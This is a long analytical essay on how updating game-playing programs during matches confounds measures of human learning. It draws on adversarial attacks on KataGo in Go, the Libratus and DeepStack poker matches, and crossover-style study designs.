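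These changes altered what an opponent needed to do to win. Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over gathering resources. If the other team avoided those fights, OpenAI Five fell behind and could not recover. Later versions avoided fights when they were behind and gathered resources instead. A team that had learned to beat an early version by avoiding fights would have found that plan much less useful in 2019.

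Berner and colleagues rated every version of the program in the final version of the game, and they acknowledge that this is biased against the older ones, which had learned under different rules. Some of a new version's lead over an old one may therefore come from knowing the current game better.

After OpenAI Five retired, its developers used its final code and settings to train a new program, Rerun, from scratch. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although the two had the same architecture. Surgery had saved a great deal of time, but it seems to have left the older program with habits that further training did not remove. Identifying the opponent that people faced therefore requires the program's parameters as well as its code.

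Berner and colleagues left minor changes, such as improvements to the hand-written scripts, out of the published list of operations. These changes might still have mattered a great deal to an opponent who had built a plan around the program's scripted purchases.

### Fair play and repeated tests

The main argument for letting developers make changes is that human players prepare between games too. In 1997, Kasparov had help from a grandmaster, a computer adviser and a chess program of his own. If he could arrive the next day with a new plan, it seems unfair to forbid his opponents to do the same. A ban would also have forced IBM to keep playing with a bug that it knew how to fix, and a win that depended on the bug would have been little evidence of chess skill.

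The two kinds of preparation were unequal. Kasparov could change his openings and strategy, but he still had to play every move with the same memory and nerves. After the 1996 match, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, described the contest to Scientific American as "one person using a brain versus many people using a tool". IBM's developers could also study years of Kasparov's games, while they prepared the new Deep Blue largely in secret. Hoane saw the balance differently, pointing out that Kasparov had been playing chess for about 28 years and that the team had put in about 25 between them.

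Players and developers can settle these questions by agreeing on terms before a match. Their agreement makes the contest fair, but it doesn't turn the match into a repeated test of one program. If Kasparov had agreed to let IBM change Deep Blue after every game, he could still have faced a different version in each of the six games. His preparation also changed between games, but no one can save a human player's state and restore it later, as developers can with a program.

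Secrecy makes the problem worse. Kasparov could not tell whether a plan had failed because the machine had always been able to counter it or because someone had changed the machine. OpenAI's record of its week in 2017 is incomplete, but it links most results to a dated version. Sumail was able to play three games against Wednesday's bot because the developers had kept it after replacing it.

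## Whether a repair removes a weakness: evidence from Go

If OpenAI had blocked the three methods that visitors used to beat its one-on-one Dota 2 bot in 2017, a slight variation on one of them might still have worked. To find out whether a repair has removed a weakness or only blocked one exploit, someone has to attack the repaired program again.

The best evidence on whether a repair removes a weakness comes from Go. KataGo is a very strong Go program that anyone can download, and its developers publish new networks as training continues. Researchers can therefore attack a frozen copy and then attack the copies released after each repair.

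### An attacker trained against one opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. The program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Researchers measure the size of the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

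In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker played against KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

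An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak checkpoints of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to later checkpoints and then let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

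Wang and colleagues attacked the repaired version in the same way as before. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The same attacker also won 97.3% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. The second weakness therefore existed before the passing rule was added, but the first attacker had found an easier way to win.

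More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games with ten million. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

### A ring with stones inside

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. In this simplified corner of a game, X marks the attacker's stones and O marks KataGo's:

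```
. X X X X X .
X O O O O O X
X O X X X O X
X O X . X O X
X O X X X O X
X O O O O O X
. X X X X . .
```

The ring has one liberty left, directly below its bottom-right stone. The attacker's inside group also has one, in the centre. If KataGo moves next, it can save the ring by playing in the centre and capturing the eight inside stones. If the attacker moves next, the attacker can capture all 16 stones of the ring.

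Real positions are looser, and KataGo has to act sooner. In a sample of 25 games that the attacker won against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to save the game came about eight moves before the capture. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the weakness came from a shortcut the network had learned for counting liberties. Each stone's count would depend on its neighbours' counts, which would work in more than 99.9% of positions. On a ring of stones, however, the network could pass a count all the way round and add it twice. Rings are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so training had seldom corrected the error.

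People find the trap easy to avoid, because they can see that the ring is in danger and capture the stones inside it. Weak players can therefore beat the attacker, which trained only against KataGo and learned to give up much of the board for a trap that KataGo falls into. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker was at some disadvantage in those games because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of a person's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped it much.

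### Kellin Pelrine learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without computer help during play. He first set up a small group for KataGo to surround, then surrounded the ring of stones KataGo had formed around it, and secured the capture before KataGo defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

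He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, or free moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat anyone. He used the same method to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate program, with each set to 100,000 visits.

The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it to a new opponent. Other people soon used it against ELF OpenGo and two more strong programs, FineArt and Sai.

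### KataGo trains on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They later added positions that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

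Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired network. The attacker then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different form. Replaying the old attack instead would have suggested that the repair had worked.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) followed KataGo through another year of repairs. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, again using rings.

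A second new attacker found a different weakness, called the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked lost survives. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but KataGo soon defeated it with more search. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, described the fault as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. He found that the network's predictions in these positions did not vary when he changed the repetition rule, so it evidently had not learned that the rule mattered there.

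In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the full version of the study, reports that against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another attacker, which built a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

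This last attacker started from an older one and needed 293 more GPU-days of training, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on one graphics processor of a standard type. That is 0.7% of all the computation used to train KataGo by then.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers wanted to fix the problem without weakening the program's ordinary play, so they used few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength. They trained the 2022 network on games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze the repaired network, trained the attacker against it, and repeated the cycle nine times.

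After each repair, the attacker it was meant to stop lost more than 95% of its games once the program used 256 visits. The repaired versions also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, trained after the ninth repair, won 59% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536.

The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In the fourth round, the repair took eight GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195. Because answering a known attack took so much less computation than finding the next one, Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might defend itself by updating while its attackers are still learning, much like the rotating rock-paper-scissors program.

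In the middle rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the versions they trained on whenever the program used 16 visits or more. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, the program would have wrongly appeared sound. The ninth attacker later beat all of the versions at 4,096 visits, so the earlier attackers had probably settled on a poor form of the attack and failed to improve it.

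The researchers also trained two attackers against only the final version, skipping the versions in between. They won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The ninth attacker had already shown that a few thousand visits were not enough to make the program safe, although they would have seemed enough from these two results alone.

### A different type of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. This fitted Wu's suggestion about a local shortcut. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant points. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it played at the level of top human professionals. It won two of three games against professionals.

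The original attacker won only 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training against it, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained attacker also did well against a small convolutional network the researchers trained for comparison, so its success did not depend on something specific to transformers. Wu and colleagues (2024) separately tested a hybrid of the two network types on a set of ring positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid handled them better than a convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

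The table shows the results for each defence. The compute figures are Tseng and colleagues' estimates, and include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. Wang and colleagues had given a higher estimate for the first figure, 14%.

| Defence | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Cost of new attacker, as a share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|---|
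| Hand-written passing rule | 0% | 95.7% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
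| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last compute figure looks high because the vision transformer was trained for only about 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. In addition, most of the attacker's compute went into its original training against KataGo. Adapting it to the vision transformer took 409 GPU-days.

The May 2024 network was the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers would have had to rework their software to run them. The attack results may not hold for those networks or for later ones.

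### One weakness or many

In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains why training on some rings did not protect KataGo against others. Rings differ in size, in number of liberties, in whether the stones inside could survive on their own, and in many other ways that combine into a vast number of cases. An attacker tends to find one or two cases that work and then has little reason to look for more, so the next repair covers only those.

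A person who can defend against one ring attack can defend against nearly all of them, because the idea is always the same, but the networks did not generalise in this way. Whether a repair removed the weakness therefore depends on how broadly the weakness is defined. The developers fixed KataGo's weakness to several kinds of ring attack, but none of the versions the researchers tested was safe against ring attacks in general.

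The repairs lowered the best known attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 97% against the 2022 network to 75% against the one from May 2024. Training on chosen positions also seems to have fixed a narrower problem. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening sequence, until its developers added positions from it to the training data. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained their vision transformer. Ryan Li, one of the professionals who tested it, played the Flying Dagger and won. He avoided it in the next game at the researchers' request and lost.

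A repaired program's success against a known exploit is weak evidence that it has become less exploitable, because its developers trained it on that exploit or wrote a rule against it. Replaying old exploits is still useful, since it shows whether the repair stopped them. Much better evidence comes from a new search for weaknesses by an attacker that can adapt to the repaired version and has enough time to do so.

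The version under attack should also stay fixed during the search. Tseng and colleagues spent 1,098 GPU-days of extra training on the ring attacker of late 2023, training it against a series of KataGo networks and switching to newer ones as they came out over several months. The next attacker trained against the May 2024 network alone, took 293 GPU-days, and ended up stronger even against the December 2023 network. The researchers think the first attacker progressed more slowly partly because of its long series of opponents and partly because of bad luck in the type of ring it settled on. With one run of each kind, they could not separate the two causes.

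### Adding a response and retraining a network

The passing rule changed what KataGo did in one situation without changing its network. Similarly, each bet size that software added to Libratus overnight filled a gap and left most of the strategy unchanged. Side effects of such repairs are fairly easy to look for. KataGo with the passing rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it, so the rule weakened it only slightly. The rule also made KataGo play on in games that were clearly decided, which human opponents find annoying.

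Retraining can change how a program plays in any position. After nine rounds of repair, the program in the study by Tseng and colleagues lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired 2022 network, which was playing ordinary Go without trying to exploit weaknesses. The repaired program was still far stronger than any person, but the repairs had made it worse at Go overall.

Retraining could also create new weaknesses, and there are signs that ordinary training does. As the vision transformer learned to play better, it became more vulnerable to the original ring attacker. Checkpoints from the same training run can also have different weaknesses. By the end of its training, Wang and colleagues' passing attacker beat KataGo's latest network almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against a much earlier network.

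It's less clear that KataGo's repairs created any of the weaknesses that later attackers found. Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so at least part of that weakness existed before the last repair. In both cases, the repairs seem to have left an existing weakness in place.

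### From trained attackers to human players

These attackers had advantages that no one has in a match. The original ring attacker trained for 545 million steps, could query KataGo's network on any position, and could lose any number of games. Its success proves that KataGo had a weakness, but not that human opponents would have found it in a week of play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did.

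Some exploits are also too delicate for people to carry out. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes Pelrine's attempts to copy the newer attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked when KataGo used a single visit, but he failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The position has to lead KataGo to offer the stones without making it search that part of the board too closely, and the trained attacker could set up such positions more precisely than he could.

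The ring attacks were more practical. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make the late-2023 version work against KataGo with 512 visits. He then tried the larger ring from the May 2024 attack and won on his third attempt against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Both times he could study the attackers' games, so his results show how quickly an expert can learn a known exploit, but not how long people would take to discover one.

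## How updating alters what the scores can show

Researchers could test each repair to KataGo by training a new attacker against a saved copy. A match with people usually produces only a score for each session, which depends both on how fast people find weaknesses and on how fast someone repairs them. The simple model below uses invented numbers to show how repairs can make the same human progress produce very different scores.

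### A model of discovery and repair

Suppose people find *d* new weaknesses in each session and exploit them immediately. Each weakness lowers the program's win rate by *c* mbb/game, averaged over all hands, until it is repaired. The repair lag is *L* sessions.

Against a frozen program, the weaknesses pile up. After *t* sessions people have found *dt* of them, and the program's win rate has fallen by

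$$\text{loss}_{\text{frozen}}(t) = c \cdot d \cdot t.$$

Against an updated program, each weakness stays open for only *L* sessions. Once the first repairs have arrived, old weaknesses close as fast as people find new ones, so about *dL* are open at any time and the loss settles near

$$\text{loss}_{\text{updated}} \approx c \cdot d \cdot L.$$

Suppose people discover one weakness every two sessions (*d* = 0.5), each weakness loses the program 10 mbb/game until it is repaired, and the updated program's weaknesses are repaired after one session. After 20 sessions, people have found ten weaknesses in either program. The frozen program is losing 10 × 0.5 × 20 = 100 mbb/game because of them, while the updated program is losing 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5. If both began with an advantage of 150 mbb/game, the frozen program now has an advantage of 50 and the updated program has one of 145. Anyone comparing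 the two score curves would conclude that people had learned a great deal about the frozen program and almost nothing about the updated one, although they found weaknesses in both at the same rate.

The number of repairs a team can make also matters. If it can make at most *k* per session and *d* is larger than *k*, the number of open weaknesses grows by *d* − *k* every session. Libratus's software worked on three bet sizes a night. If people found four weaknesses a day against a program with that limit, one more would stay open each day. The program's results would worsen steadily at a quarter of the rate of a frozen program's, so the scores would show that people were learning but greatly understate how much.

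### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that people find weaknesses at a steady rate, that the weaknesses are independent, that their harmful effects add up, and that every repair works perfectly. All of these assumptions can fail in real matches.

When two exploits apply to the same hands, the player can't add their gains together. Suppose one is worth 10 mbb/game and the other 12. Knowing both is worth only 12, because he can't use both in one hand. A frozen program's losses can therefore level off while people are still discovering exploits, and those losses can never exceed its exploitability. The overlap also makes repairs less valuable. If the developers close the better exploit, the player switches to the other one, and the repair saves the program 2 mbb/game instead of 12.

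Finding one weakness can make related ones easier to find, as happened with ring attacks in Go. People then discover weaknesses more quickly, and a frozen program's losses grow faster and faster. In an updated program, one repair can also fix several related weaknesses that nobody has found yet, which slows later discovery.

If some repairs fail, as several of KataGo's did, weaknesses stay open longer. Suppose a fraction *q* of repairs fail and people find the surviving version of the exploit immediately. Each weakness then needs 1/(1 − *q*) repairs on average, and the loss settles near *cdL*/(1 − *q*). If half the repairs fail, the loss in the example doubles to 10 mbb/game, which is still far below the frozen program's 100. But the team must make twice as many repairs, so it may fall behind even when *d* is smaller than *k*.

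A change can also make the program worse. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, describes a change the team made partway through its 2015 match. Claudico sometimes made enormous bets in the last betting round, and the team decided it was choosing the wrong hands to bluff with, so they removed those bets. Dong Kim told him afterwards that, according to the players' analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. Such bets are rare and their results vary hugely, so the players could have been mistaken. If they were right, the change made Claudico worse, and its opponents' results would have improved even if they had learned nothing.

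Updating may also affect how often players discover weaknesses. Players who find a good exploit against a frozen program can keep using it and stop looking for others. Against an updated program they have to keep searching, so they might find more weaknesses in total, unless they get discouraged and give up.

### Hiding and outpacing

Updates *hide* learning when people are finding weaknesses in the program but the score stays flat. They *outpace* learning when they fix a weakness before people have gained enough from exploiting it to justify the effort of finding it. Updates can hide learning without outpacing it.

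Suppose the two sides play 6,000 hands per session, the average in the Libratus match. An exploit worth 10 mbb/game then earns 60 big blinds per session. Finding it takes 1,500 hands of experiments, which cost the players an extra 100 mbb/game, or 150 big blinds altogether.

- Against a frozen program with 19 sessions left, the exploit earns 1,140 big blinds, so the experiments are well worth their cost.
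- With a repair lag of five sessions, it earns 300 and still leaves a profit of 150. The program's loss to open weaknesses settles near 25 mbb/game, so the score is flat even though every discovery pays. The updates are hiding the learning but not outpacing it.
- With a lag of one session, it earns only 60, and the players would have done better not to look for it. The updates have outpaced them.

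Players whose progress is only hidden by the updates will start to gain on the program as soon as repairs slow down. But if the program is repaired faster than players can find new weaknesses, they have a reason to stop searching, at least until they expect the repairs to end.

A flat score also fits a third explanation, that people found no weaknesses. In the original example, the updated program would then lose nothing to open weaknesses instead of 5 mbb/game. Playing more hands can't distinguish the two cases, because nobody knows the program's starting advantage. A program that starts 150 mbb/game ahead and loses 5 to exploits gets the same results as one that starts 145 ahead and has no weakness that anyone can find. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the score, such as the players' notes or games against an older version.

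### What a pooled average estimates

Brown and Sandholm report that Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, with a P value of 0.0002 calculated as if neither the program nor the people changed during the match. They write in a note that treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate" because both sides adapted, but their reasoning suggests they meant "not entirely appropriate". They say they included the confidence figures to give readers some intuition for the role of luck.

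If Libratus's expected win rate on day *i* was *μ*ᵢ, and the two sides played *n*ᵢ hands that day, the match average estimates

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i n_i \mu_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

This win rate is an average over as many as 20 versions of the program and four people who were also changing, so it may differ from the win rate on any particular day. In the model, the frozen program's advantage falls from 150 to 50 mbb/game over 20 sessions and averages about 100. Using that average to predict the next session would overestimate the advantage by about a factor of two.

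The adaptation does little to weaken the test for luck. A change of 100 mbb/game in Libratus's win rate from one day to another would be a tenth of a big blind per hand, while luck typically shifted the result of a single hand by about 14 big blinds. Each deal is also fresh, so good luck in one hand does not carry over to the next, even if the strategies do. The P value is therefore good evidence that Libratus was stronger on average over these 20 days.

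Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by grouping hands. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, treats each separate block of 100 hands as one observation. A day would be a natural block in the Libratus match, but averaging the days would still combine results from different versions of the program.

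### How large a change the Libratus match could detect

The published P value of 0.0002 means the result, 147 mbb/game, was about 3.7 standard errors from zero. The standard error, which measures the noise in the match, was therefore about 147 / 3.7 ≈ 40 mbb/game.

The Claudico match gives a rough check. The professionals won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 92 mbb/game, over 80,000 hands. If the noise per hand were the same as in the Libratus match, the standard error would be about 48 mbb/game, so the result would be 1.9 standard errors from zero. That agrees with Ganzfried, who says the result was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

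Comparing the two halves of the match, as with Pluribus, raises the standard error by a factor of √2 for each half and by √2 again for the difference:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{half}} \approx 40\sqrt{2} \approx 56, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx 56\sqrt{2} \approx 80.$$

A difference between the halves would have to reach about 155 mbb/game to be significant at the usual 5% level, which is more than Libratus's margin of victory. A true change of 155 would reach that threshold only half the time, and the change would have to be about 220 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

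According to published scores, Libratus was $693,531 ahead after 56,732 hands, nearly halfway through the match, and $1,766,250 ahead at the end. It therefore won about 122 mbb/game in the first part and 170 in the second, a rise of 47. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −108 to +202, so Libratus's underlying win rate may have improved a good deal, stayed the same or become worse.

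Dividing the match after the sixth day gives a larger difference. The professionals had cut the lead to within $50,000 by then. At about 6,000 hands a day, Libratus had won no more than 14 mbb/game up to that point, and it won at least 204 mbb/game over the rest of the match. The difference is 2.2 standard errors, which would normally count as significant, but the sixth day stands out only because the professionals had almost caught up. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the scores gives many chances to find a large difference, so the usual 5% threshold no longer applies.

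Human learning would probably not have been detectable in the scores even if Libratus had been frozen. In the model, the frozen program's win rate falls by 5 mbb/game per session, so it does 50 mbb/game worse in the second half than in the first. With as much noise as in the Libratus match, comparing the halves would detect this drop only about one time in ten. Fitting a straight line through the 20 daily results would hardly do better. We can therefore infer little about whether the professionals were learning from the absence of a visible human recovery.

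More hands would reduce the noise, but they would not show who had improved, because the score responds only to the difference between the two sides:

$$\text{change in win rate} = \text{program's improvement} - \text{people's improvement}.$$

Even if the rise of 47 mbb/game were exact, it would not show how much Libratus improved. Libratus could have improved by 47 while the professionals stayed the same, improved by 147 while they improved by 100, or stayed the same while they got worse.

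### Other causes of a trend

People can get worse because they are tired. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), Juho Kim and Tuomas Sandholm describe the Libratus match as lasting from morning to evening for 20 days, and the professionals also studied the day's hands at night. Fatigue would have made Libratus look as if it were improving, and could have cancelled out some of what the players learned. The professionals who played Pluribus had easier conditions, typically playing four hours a day with a break of at least ten minutes every two hours (Brown and Sandholm, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

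Incentives can change during a match even if the prize rules stay the same. In the Libratus match, a player in last place near the end would still receive his guaranteed $20,000 however many more chips he lost, so he could gamble on catching up without risking any prize money. If gambling made his play worse on average, Libratus's win rate would rise over the final days without any change in the program. The published results don't show whether this happened.

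Organisers can weaken this effect by hiding from players the score that determines their pay. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) describes 7,500 hands that Dong Kim later played against another poker program. His pay depended on a luck-adjusted score, so he did not know exactly how he was doing. The same paper notes that luck made it impossible to compare the four people who had played Libratus. Good cards may therefore explain much of Kim's larger share of that prize pool.

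Players dropping out can also create a trend in the scores. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, asked 33 professionals to play 3,000 hands each against DeepStack, whose strategy stayed the same. Only 11 finished. After adjustment for luck, DeepStack won 486 mbb/game over all hands but 394 against the players who finished, which implies about 740 against those who did not. A graph of the average result at each stage would include everyone at the start and only the finishers at the end. It would probably show DeepStack's winnings falling, even if no player had improved.

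A match can also mislead if someone decides when to end it after looking at the score. Suppose two equally strong sides play up to 20 equal sessions, and the organiser tests the total after each one, stopping if the result is significant at the 5% level. The organiser will wrongly declare a winner about a quarter of the time. Even a few extra hands can change the measured win rate. Participants in the main Pluribus experiment accidentally played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm excluded them, but including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

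### Reducing the noise in poker results

Poker researchers have two main ways to remove luck from results without playing more hands. One is to deal *duplicate hands*, as the organisers of the Libratus match did. For example, one professional might win $5,000 with a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings. In another room, his partner holds the kings and loses $10,000 to the program's aces. The program comes out $5,000 ahead over the two hands because it won more with the better cards than the first professional did.

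Programs can replay the same cards against each other with the seats swapped, as in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains that a program's duplicate score is how much more it won than its opponent did in the same position, averaged over both positions. People would remember the cards, so the Claudico and Libratus matches used pairs of players instead. Pairing makes the team's score more reliable, but it is less useful for tracking one person's learning because every comparison also depends on that person's partner.

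Duplicate hands do not remove the luck in the players' own choices, such as a random bluff that happens to run into a strong hand. AIVAT, the method that Brown and Sandholm used for Pluribus, deals with more of it. In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues add a correction for every event whose probabilities they know:

$$\text{correction} = \text{expected value before the event} - \text{estimated value after it}.$$

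Suppose all betting is over with one card to come, and the program has a 70% chance of winning a $1,000 pot. Its expected share of the pot is $700. If it wins, the correction subtracts $300, and if it loses, the correction adds $700. Its adjusted result is $700 either way, so the luck of the last card doesn't affect that result.

AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way, since the researchers know how likely each one was. It also averages the program's results over all the cards the program could have held. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and so would have responded the same way to the same bets. It can't correct for a person's choices because nobody knows their probabilities.

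Earlier in a hand, the values are only estimates. Poor estimates leave more noise in the result but don't favour either side, because the corrections average zero as long as the researchers use the correct probabilities. The table shows the measured gains. MIVAT, an older method, corrects only for chance events such as the cards. *Imaginary observations* are averages over other cards the program could have held. The last column is calculated from the reduction in standard deviation, since the number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

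| Method and test | Reduction in standard deviation | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| MIVAT, two-player no-limit poker between programs | 18% | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations, same test | 39% | 37% |
| AIVAT, same test | 68% | 10% |
| AIVAT, Pluribus | About 67% | 11% |
| AIVAT, DeepStack | 85% | 2% |

The results of the first three tests depend partly on crude value estimates that did not distinguish between most card situations. AIVAT worked better with DeepStack's network for estimating the value of a hand, and reduced the 95% margin of error on DeepStack's overall win rate from 220 to 40 mbb/game.

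For individual players, the adjustment can reverse the result. After 3,000 hands, Martin Sturc was 515 mbb/game ahead of DeepStack in chips, but *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* puts DeepStack 70 mbb/game ahead after adjustment, with a margin of error of 119. Despite his chip lead, Sturc had probably not worked out how to beat the program.

According to Kim and Sandholm, Pluribus also finished its main experiment behind in chips and was ahead only in the adjusted score. When the adjustment decides who is ahead, it is important to choose the value estimates before seeing the hands. To show why, Kim and Sandholm fitted the estimates to the Pluribus data afterwards and made all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game at once, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other fitted estimates, they could make Pluribus look like a clear winner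 or a clear loser in the same hands. They stress that Brown and Sandholm's original result was correct.

Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates could cut the number of hands needed by up to a further 43%, though doing so may introduce some bias. An analyst using this method to look for a trend would need to be especially careful, because a bias that changed from one session to the next could look like learning.

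For an updated program, AIVAT needs the probabilities from the version that played each hand, so the developers have to save every version. They should also avoid scoring hands with value estimates that they revised after seeing those hands. Estimates saved before the hands were played would be safe.

If AIVAT had reduced the noise in the Libratus match by 68%, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would have fallen from about 80 to 25 mbb/game, and a difference of about 50 would have been significant. That might have been enough to show whether Libratus's margin over the professionals was growing, but not how much of the change came from its repairs and how much from their play.

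## Study designs that separate human learning from changes in the machine

Even with most of the luck removed, a match score reflects changes in both the players and the program. To separate these effects, organisers need games in which only one side has changed. They can have experienced players face the old version of the program again, and new players face the updated one.

### The two-by-two design

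Suppose developers update a program halfway through an event, and the organisers then arrange games for every combination of player and version. The experienced players have practised against the original version only. These are the program's win rates, using invented numbers:

| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| New players | 70% | 71% |
| Experienced players | 50% | 68% |

Human learning cut the original version's win rate by 20 points, from 70% to 50%. Against experienced players, the update raised the win rate from 50% to 68%, recovering 18 of those points. Against new players, it raised the win rate by only 1 point, so the program had barely become stronger in general. An ordinary match would produce only two of these figures, 70% at the start and 68% at the end, and would therefore show only a 2-point drop.

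Practice gained players 20 points against the original version but only 71 − 68 = 3 points against the updated one. The other 17 points therefore depended on something that the update changed. The remaining 3 points could reflect a weakness that the update did not fix, or the players may have become better at the game.

The 18-point recovery doesn't prove that the update removed any weaknesses. The experienced players had never practised against the new version, so it may have beaten them because it was unfamiliar. To find out, the organisers could freeze the updated version and give the same players as much practice against it as they had against the original. If its win rate also fell to 50%, the update would have given the program only a temporary advantage.

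Organisers should choose at random who practises. Otherwise the experienced players may be people who were better from the start, or who enjoyed winning and so kept playing. If players share their discoveries, organisers should assign whole groups at random and keep the groups apart. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes a similar arrangement in medical research, in which whole groups switch between treatments together.

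To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20 points of human learning at the 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 90 games in each of the two cells they compare. Showing that practice helped more against one version than the other, a difference of 17 points, would take about 240 games in each of the four cells. Detecting the 1-point general gain would take about 33,000 games per cell. These figures treat games as independent, but one person's games tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more.

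### When the same people play both versions

Experts are scarce, so organisers will want each one to play both versions of the program. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. In the simplest form, half the participants receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that each person serves as their own comparison, so a crossover trial can in theory be as precise as a trial with separate groups while using half as many people. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* recommends the design partly because patients are hard to recruit.

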